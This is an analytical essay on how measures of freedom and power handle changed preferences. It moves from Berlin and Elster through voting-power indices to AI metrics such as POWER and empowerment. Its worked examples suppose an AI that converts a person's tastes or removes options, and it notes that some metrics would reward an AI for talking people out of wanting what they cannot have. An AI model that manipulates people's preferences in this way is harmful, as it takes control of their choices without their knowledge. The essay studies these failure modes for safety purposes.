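The philosopher Isaiah Berlin separated freedom from desire because his earlier definition implied that people could become freer by wanting less. In the original version of his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he described freedom as the absence of obstacles to fulfilling one's desires. Suppose a prisoner wants ten things and can have four of them. If he stops wanting the other six, he is free by this definition, even though the prison hasn't changed.

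Berlin later corrected the definition because it would allow rulers to make people free by conditioning them out of desires the rulers had decided not to satisfy. He proposed to measure freedom by the doors open to a person, whether or not the person wants to go through them. He didn't think counting the doors was enough, because how easy each one is to use and how important it is in the person's life also matter. A door's importance may depend on the person's desires, so Berlin's correction does not entirely remove desires from the measure.

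In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster called the prisoner's adjustment "adaptive preference formation". In the fable, the fox can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want what is possible, because the fox doesn't notice his change of mind. People's tastes also tend to lean towards what they already have, and Von Weizsäcker used this related tendency to rank economic outcomes consistently. Elster saw such adaptation as a reason to doubt whether satisfying people's wants always makes them better off.

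Elster measured freedom by counting the things that a person wants to do, is free to do and is also free not to do, giving more weight to the important ones. Staying at home doesn't count for someone who is locked in, even if they have come to like it. If the door is open and they know it, the lack of an alternative can't explain why they want to stay. The test is useful but narrow, and Elster accepted that other dubious processes could still have produced the desire. For example, a desire created by persuasion can pass the test if the persuader doesn't remove any options.

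Elster also doubted that rulers could deliberately produce resignation in their subjects. People may resign themselves without anyone making them, even when their resignation suits the rulers. Lukes disagrees, and cites John Stuart Mill's account of how Victorian women were brought up to accept their subjection. The disagreement matters because an adaptive preference could be evidence of a lack of options or of somebody's power, and we can't tell which from the preference alone.

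### Votes and inclinations

Describing a person's options as a menu also assumes that the person can choose any item on it. When several people act, each person chooses only their own action, and the outcome also depends on what the others do. Barberà and colleagues credit the economist Kaushik Basu with pointing out that this makes it unclear what a person's opportunity set is.

Voting shows the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) describes the early European Economic Community, in which France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 votes. The other countries all had even numbers of votes, so they could never reach exactly 11, and Luxembourg's vote never affected the result. Other proposals also needed the support of at least four countries.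 Luxembourg could decide these only when the three largest countries were in favour and the other two were against.

This calculation assumes that each country votes as it wishes. In *A Theory of Decisional Power* (1982), Cornelis Hoede and Robert Bakker separated a voter's inclination, the way they would vote if left alone, from the vote they cast after others have influenced them. Let i be the list of inclinations, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. An influence function B turns this list into votes, and a group decision rule g turns the votes into a result, again +1 or −1. The Hoede and Bakker index for voter k is

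HBₖ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ g(B(i))

where n is the number of voters and the sum covers every list in which k is inclined to vote yes. The model assumes that reversing everyone's inclinations reverses the result. The index therefore equals the share of cases in which the result matches k's inclination minus the share in which it doesn't, with all possible lists counted equally.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Cara decide by majority. The table covers the cases in which Anna is inclined to vote yes, and the other four are mirror images:

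| Inclinations of Anna, Ben and Cara | Result if all vote as inclined | Result if Ben copies Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes, yes, no | Yes | Yes |
| Yes, no, yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes, no, no | No | Yes |

If everyone votes as inclined, the result matches each person's inclination in three cases out of four, so each has an index of 3/4 − 1/4, or 1/2. If Ben copies Anna, the result always matches her inclination, and her index rises to 1. The result now matches Ben's and Cara's inclinations only half the time, so both have an index of 0. Cara has lost her power over the result even though nobody has influenced her vote.

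The index measures power over the group's decision, which may differ from influence over a person. Michel Grabisch and Agnieszka Rusinowska measure influence over a person directly in *A Model of Influence in a Social Network* (2010). In the simplest version, Anna's influence over Ben is the share of cases in which he votes according to her inclination, out of all the cases in which their inclinations differ. The share is 1 if he always copies her.

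Suppose instead that Ben gives way only when Anna and Cara both disagree with him. Anna's influence on him is 1/2, because Cara agrees with Anna in half of the cases where Anna disagrees with Ben. But Anna and Cara already have a majority whenever Ben gives way, so their influence on his vote doesn't change the group's decisions, and everyone's index stays at 1/2.

In all these calculations, influence changes a person's vote but not their inclination. When Ben copies Anna against his own inclination, the model still records that inclination, so the index can register that he has lost. If Anna had changed his inclination beforehand, he would appear to get his way every time.

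Grabisch and Rusinowska's later work lets opinions change over several rounds, with each round starting from the opinions the previous one produced. Suppose Ben copies Anna's latest opinion and Cara copies Ben's. If Anna starts at yes and the others at no, Ben switches to yes in the first round and Cara in the second. The final opinions are unanimous, but Ben and Cara lost the vote if it is judged by their initial inclinations. Although opinions change, the rule by which each person responds to the others stays fixed, and the model doesn't distinguish someone who has been persuaded from someone who merely goes along.

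## What option counts register when a preference is changed

Measures that count options could miss a changed preference, because a person who has come to want something else may have as many options as before. Hoede and Bakker's voting index misses such changes. A small made-up example shows when a measure misses the change, using figures that follow from each measure's published definition.

### An AI with two levers

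A person picks one of two items, A or B (say, a piano or a guitar), and keeps it for good. The person now likes A, and they pick the item they like if it is available. Before they pick, an AI may be able to use a taste lever, which can make them like B instead, or a menu lever, which can take either item off the menu.

Suppose the AI's move and the person's pick happen in a single step, and each lasting outcome has an independent reward spread evenly between 0 and 1. POWER, the average success of an agent over many possible goals, is then k/(k + 1) for an agent that can choose among k outcomes. The table gives the AI's POWER:

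| The AI's levers | Outcomes it can choose from | POWER if states record item and taste | POWER if states record only the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Has A, likes A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Taste | Has A, likes A; has B, likes B | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Menu | Has A, likes A; has B, likes A | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Both | All four combinations | 4/5 | 2/3 |

POWER can therefore increase when an AI gains control over someone else's preferences. Gaining the taste lever raises the AI's POWER from 1/2 to 2/3, or from 2/3 to 4/5 if it already has the menu lever and states record taste. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER cannot exceed the average of the highest reward in the environment, and that an agent reaches this limit if it can move immediately to any state and stay there. With both levers, the AI is as close to that position as this small world allows.

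An AI that can persuade a pianist to play the guitar has exactly as much POWER as one that can close every piano shop. If states record only which instrument the pianist ends up with, an AI that can already close the shops gains no POWER from also being able to persuade the pianist, because both abilities let it reach the same two states.

A finer description has the opposite effect. If states recorded ten shades of taste and the AI could produce any of them, the taste lever alone would give it a POWER of 10/11, while the menu lever would still give 2/3. Thorstad's objection to counting states applies here because the modeller's choice of detail determines how powerful persuasion looks.

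How much detail the description of an outcome needs depends on what the AI's goal might be. A shop's recommender that is rewarded only for the sale has no further use for the customer's taste, so describing the outcome by the item alone may be enough. For a political movement that wants believers, the person's changed preference is itself the outcome that matters.

### Why the person's POWER stays the same

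With the full menu, the person can have either item, so their own POWER is 2/3. Removing A reduces it to 1/2. If the AI changes their taste instead, they can still have either item, and their POWER stays at 2/3. The person ends up with B in both cases, but POWER shows a loss only when A is removed.

This result doesn't depend on the example. It holds whenever a change in the preference state θ leaves the person's actions and their consequences as they were:

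1. A policy followed from state s spends a certain amount of expected, discounted time in each state. Call this list of times f, and let F(s) be the set of all lists that some policy can produce.
2. For a reward function R, the value of a policy is the sum of f(s′)R(s′) over all states s′. The optimal value is the largest such sum that F(s) allows.
3. F(s) depends only on which actions the person can take and where those actions lead. If the change in θ affects neither, F(s) is the same before and after.
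4. The optimal value is then the same for every R, so its average is the same for every distribution of reward functions.

Suppose R gives 0.9 to having A and 0.2 to having B. The optimal value is 0.9 both before and after the AI changes the person's taste, because it measures the best they could do under R, whatever they actually choose. After the change they will take B, which is worth only 0.2 under R.

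Weighting the options differently would not help. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* ranks one position above another if the set of futures it allows contains the other's set. Equivalently, the first position has at least as high an optimal value for every possible utility function. POWER and empowerment (the information that actions can carry about later states) each turn such a set into a number. Measures of this kind can disagree about positions that the ranking does not order, but each must score two positions equally if they allow exactly the same futures.

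The proof assumes that changing a person's preferences doesn't change what their actions lead to, and real changes of taste often break this condition. A new craving might weaken someone's ability to carry out plans, or a shop might charge more once it knows what a customer likes. POWER can change in these cases, but only because of such side effects, not because of the new taste itself.

The proof also assumes that R depends only on the outside world. If R also depends on the person's taste, the optimal value for a particular R may be different after the change. With independent, evenly spread rewards, the average optimal value is still 2/3, because the person still chooses between two outcomes. A distribution that favoured some tastes over others would give a different average, but someone would have to decide which tastes to favour.

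The change of taste still has no effect on the measure if we replace the best policy with the one the person actually follows, because the sampled goals have no connection with what the person wants. Someone who always picks A receives an average reward of 1/2, and so does someone who always picks B.

Berlin separated freedom from desire so that a prisoner could not become freer by wanting less. A measure that leaves out desire has this advantage, but it also does not register when someone changes a person's desires.

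### An AI that always changes the taste first

So far the person has still been able to pick A, whatever they now prefer. If the AI instead always changes their preference to B before they choose, and they then always pick B, the value of this outcome depends on which rewards we use.

Judged by the rewards drawn before the conversion, B is worth 1/2 on average, the same as if the AI had removed A. Judging by the rewards afterwards requires an assumption about how conversion changes the person's ratings. If it keeps the same two numbers but attaches the higher one to B, the person receives 2/3 on average, the same as with a free choice. The initial-reward objective of Carroll and colleagues would give 1/2, and their real-time-reward objective would give 2/3 under this assumption.

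The figure of 1/2 also understates the loss to someone who prefers A. Half of the sampled reward functions already favoured B, and conversion causes no loss under those. Under the other half, B has the lower of the two rewards, which averages 1/3. This person's average reward, judged by their original preferences, falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) offers another way to describe the disagreement. It represents a person by a reward function R and a planner p, the rule that turns R into behaviour. A converted person might have a new R and an unchanged planner. Alternatively, R might be unchanged, and the AI might have overridden it by forcing the person into a different policy.

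The paper uses the second description for manipulative advertisements and treats informative ones as legitimate. It detects overriding by comparing what the person does with what would be better according to their R, which is a clear test once R is known. But the converted person behaves identically under both descriptions, so establishing whether R has changed requires evidence other than their behavior.

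### When the measure includes a model of behaviour

Heitzig and Potham measure a person's power by how well they could attain each possible goal, given a model of how they would act if they had it. Here the possible goals are to have A and to have B. If delay hardly matters, the results are:

| Situation | Person's POWER | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| Full menu | 2/3 | 1 bit |
| A removed | 1/2 | 0 bits |
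| Full menu, converted to B | 2/3 | 1 or 0 bits |

The last figure depends on the model of behaviour, which can account for what the AI did to the person. If the model predicts that a converted person would still pick A when A is assumed to be their goal, they can attain both goals and have 1 bit. If it predicts that they would pick B whatever their goal, they can attain only one and have 0 bits.

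Heitzig and Potham's mixture of habit and planning allows for cases in between. Suppose conversion gives someone a habit of picking B, which they follow with probability ν, and they otherwise plan without mistakes. They attain B with certainty and A with probability 1 − ν. With the exponent ζ that Heitzig and Potham favour, which is 2, their power is

log₂(1 + (1 − ν)²)

If ν is 0.5, power after conversion is about 0.32 bits. But the person may already have had an equally strong habit of picking A, in which case the formula also gives 0.32 bits for their power before conversion. Conversion reduces power only if the new habit is harder to override than the old one. For example, replacing a mild habit (ν = 0.1) with a near-compulsion (ν = 0.8) reduces power from 0.86 bits to 0.06.

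This describes addiction reasonably well but gentle persuasion less well, because persuasion can completely change someone's taste without changing their measured power. It also implies that an AI could empower a devoted pianist by weakening their habit of playing, even if the pianist values that habit.

### Letting the sampled goals follow the preference

POWER ignores the person's taste because it draws goals without regard to θ. One could instead draw them from a distribution that depends on θ. Suppose it draws the same two numbers as before but always attaches the higher one to the item that the person currently likes:

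| Situation | POWER, goals independent of taste | POWER, goals that follow taste |
|---|---|---|
| Full menu, likes A | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Full menu, converted to B | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A removed, still likes A | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| A removed, converted to B | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The new measure better reflects how much a person loses when the item they like is removed. But conversion still doesn't change the measure when the menu is full, and once A is gone, conversion doubles the person's POWER, returning it to its original level. An AI rewarded for increasing this number would have a reason to talk people out of wanting what they can't have.

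It could also make people easier to please. If a contented person rated both items somewhere between 1/2 and 1, their POWER with the full menu would be 5/6. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* raises the related objection that ordinary POWER is high in any state where the agent gets reward whatever it does, even though it controls nothing there.

This change is close to Heitzig and Potham's suggestion of weighting possible goals by a changing estimate of what the person wants. Suppose the weights are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Because the weights sum to 1, the full menu now scores 0 bits. Removing A reduces the score to −3.3 bits. If the AI then converts the person, swapping the weights, the score recovers to −0.15 bits.

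Heitzig and Potham point out that a designer could choose a point between a robot that purely empowers people and one that purely assists them by adjusting how fast it learns and unlearns goals. Slower learning would delay the gain from conversion, but a lasting conversion would still eventually produce one.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid this problem within a single interaction. Their distribution over goals describes an observer's beliefs before the interaction starts and doesn't depend on what the robot does. They also allow a designer to estimate the distribution from how often people had each goal in a set of interactions. If a robot had already changed people's goals during those interactions, the estimate would include the robot's influence.

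### Measuring how much an AI's actions determine a taste

Klyubin and colleagues intended empowerment to apply to any agent in any world, so one can also measure the capacity of the channel from an AI's actions to a person's θ. A taste lever that always works has a capacity of 1 bit. A lever that works half the time and otherwise leaves the person liking A has a capacity of about 0.32 bits.

The menu lever has a capacity of 0 bits if a person who loses A still likes it, so this measure, unlike POWER, can distinguish persuasion from removing an option. If people instead come to like whatever is left, the menu lever also has a capacity of 1 bit, which seems right because removing an item then changes their taste.

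Empowerment requires an agent to sense its effects as well as cause them. Real systems don't observe θ. An AI that observes only which item people take would score 1 bit with either lever, because it can't tell a person who has come to like B from one who had no alternative. To measure the channel to θ, a researcher needs separate evidence of what people want.

The measure also has to cover what the AI could do, not only what it does. If an AI converts everyone it meets, its actions never vary, so they carry no information about anyone's taste. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the same point about people who pursue a known goal without randomness. They generate no information by this kind of measure, however much they achieve.

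Measuring power as a distance avoids that problem. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* defines an adviser's power as the furthest it could move the probabilities of a person's states and actions from what they would be without the adviser. Applied to θ, this measure is 1 for a taste lever that always works and 0.5 for one that works half the time. An AI that always uses its lever actually moves people that far.

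The paper concedes that such a distance depends only on probabilities, so it would count turning a pianist into a guitarist as much as turning a moderate into an extremist. It also counts the capacity to harm the same as the capacity to help, which the paper defends as appropriate for measuring a threat.

Researchers have trained agents with information measures of influence, though they measured behaviour, not preferences. *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) rewards an agent for "influence", the information between its recent actions and its subsequent observations of another agent. It also rewards "impressionability", the information between the agent's observations of the other and its own next actions. Each agent records its last 20 short stretches of interaction and earns more when recent ones have increased the information, so the reward favours new influence over a settled routine.

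Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe two earlier examples. One rewarded agents for the mutual information between their actions and another agent's. The other combined the empowerment of a computer-game companion, the empowerment of its player, and the capacity of a channel between them.

None of these quantities distinguishes teaching from manipulation. A music teacher who can either bring a pupil to love the guitar or leave the pupil's taste alone has 1 bit of control over that taste, and so does a manipulator with the same success rate. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes manipulation along four axes, none of which is the amount of influence: whether the system has an incentive to change people, acts with intent, acts covertly, and causes harm.

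But as the paper points out, a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, because its reward usually depends on what they do. A high capacity for influence is therefore a good reason to examine a system more closely, even though it doesn't show that the system has done anything wrong.

### Counting the preferences a person can choose

The remaining possibility is to treat a person's taste as one of the things they might control. Kanwal and Tran come close to this when they argue that empowerment can't be judged by external states alone and has to include how a policy affects beliefs and preferences. They don't give a formula, but the two-item example supplies one. Suppose the person can decide both which item to have and which to like:

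| Situation | Outcomes the person can choose from | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 4 | 4/5 | 2 bits |
| AI fixes the taste at B | 2 | 2/3 | 1 bit |
| AI removes A | 2 | 2/3 | 1 bit |
| AI does both | 1 | 1/2 | 0 bits |

Changing someone's taste now counts as a loss of power. In the total, this still looks the same as removing an item, but one could report control over items and control over tastes as two separate numbers.

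But few people can decide what to like. Someone who dislikes mushrooms can't simply choose to enjoy them, although they might learn to over several months. If the person in the example had no control over their taste, they had only two outcomes and a POWER of 2/3 both before and after the AI's conversion. The measure therefore protects only people who can already shape their own tastes, and those who can't may be easier to influence.

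POWER also fails to register reversible changes. If the AI converts the person but gives them a button that undoes the change, all four outcomes are still available and their POWER is still 4/5. The button counts toward their POWER because some possible goals would make pressing it worthwhile, even though a person who now loves the guitar has no wish to press it.

An AI could also increase the count without giving people anything they value. It might offer easy control over a hundred trivial tastes, such as favourite wallpaper colours, while steering their politics. Empowerment already has this weakness, because it counts control over switches that nobody cares about.

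*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* suggests a stricter approach, which is to count only what a person can guarantee. For each utility function, it asks how well the person could do if the adviser chose the worst possible messages. Suppose the person picks an item and the AI can then set their taste, and suppose rewards depend on both. For each item, the person can be sure only of the worse of two rewards, so they choose the item whose worse reward is higher. On average this gives

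1 − ∫₀¹ (2x − x²)² dx = 7/15

or about 0.47. If nobody could change their taste, the figure would be 2/3. If the AI had only the menu lever and used it in the worst way, they could guarantee just the lower of two rewards, or 1/3.

The guarantee falls even if the AI never uses its lever. The paper connects this to the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination, which holds that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, whether or not they do. A person is no better protected when the AI with the taste lever is benevolent, because they couldn't resist if it stopped being so.

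Applying the guarantee to tastes extends the paper, whose model keeps the person's utility function fixed and leaves changes in preferences to later work. The paper describes that omitted case as "hands free, aim moved" and says its model covers Dahl's and Bachrach and Baratz's kinds of power but not Lukes's. The extension also depends on recording taste in the state. If rewards depended only on the item, the person could ignore the taste lever and guarantee the full 2/3.

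### Judging values instead of options

Disempowerment can be measured without counting options. *Who's in Charge?* considers someone writing a public comment about a piece of land. An AI assistant might lead them to believe that a forest with endangered species is degraded scrubland. It might pressure them, without their noticing, into the view that economic needs should override environmental protection. Or they might see the facts and values clearly but submit a comment that fails to reflect their position. The paper counts each case as a loss of "situational empowerment", even though the person could have written any comment they liked.

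By this standard, an AI would disempower someone if it converted them to B with false claims or unnoticed pressure, but not if it gave them good reasons that they thought through. The measure thus distinguishes two cases that are the same in terms of information about θ.

The paper's measure can miss losses that option counts would register. Removing A would matter only if the person then acted against their values, and the loss of an item they had never considered might not register. The paper also doesn't count it as disempowering when technology changes people's behaviour and their skills decline, though Heitzig and Potham's measure would register the decline if people became less able to attain their goals. A designer might therefore want both kinds of measure, but would still have to decide what makes a change of values authentic.

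### The models side by side

The models differ in where they represent a person's preference and in what they compare a change with. In the table, "baseline" means the course of events without the influence, as each model defines it.

| Model | Where the preference sits | Baseline | Who evaluates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User tampering (Kasirzadeh and Evans) | Hidden cause of clicks | The policy learned if recommendations didn't affect preferences | Nobody; reward counts clicks | Whether the user is worse off |
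| Path-specific objectives (Farquhar and colleagues) | Delicate part of the state | Forecast under a default action or trusted policy | The person as forecast | Influence that needs no incentive |
| Preference-shift penalty (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues) | Hidden state inferred from clicks | Initial preferences and those under a random feed | Present, initial and random-feed selves, added together | Whether the person welcomes the change |
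| Dynamic Reward MDP (Carroll and colleagues) | Parameter of the reward function | Natural evolution under inaction | Whichever selves the chosen objective counts | Which selves ought to count |
| Constructive Alignment (Kanwal and Tran) | Layers, separate from beliefs | A policy that designers choose | Estimated well-being, with a check by the final self | How to measure its conditions |
| POWER (Turner and colleagues) | Nowhere; sampled rewards stand for goals | None | Every sampled reward function | Changes of taste that leave options alone |
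| POWER for a human and an AI (Harris and simonsdsuo) | Reward functions fixed before the AI trains | Human habits learned beside a random AI | Each agent's fixed reward function | Persuasion |
| Power over a teammate (Li and Dennis) | Each agent's fixed reward function | The teammate's usual behaviour | The affected agent | Changed goals and withheld help |
| Empowerment (Klyubin and colleagues) | Nowhere | None | Nobody | Whether people want or intend the results |
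| Individual power (Heitzig and Potham) | A list of possible goals, none marked as actual | None | Every possible goal, counted equally | Conversion, unless the behaviour model includes it |
| Control lost to an adviser (*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*) | Fixed initial utility function | The person acting without the adviser | The initial self | Changes in what the person wants |
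| Counting menu options (Pattanaik and Xu) | Nowhere | None | Nobody | How similar or how good the options are |
| Preference for flexibility (Kreps) | Uncertain future taste | None | Every possible future taste | Menus that change tastes |
| Decisional power (Hoede and Bakker) | Inclination before others' influence | Everyone voting as inclined | The voter's recorded inclination | Influence on the inclination itself |
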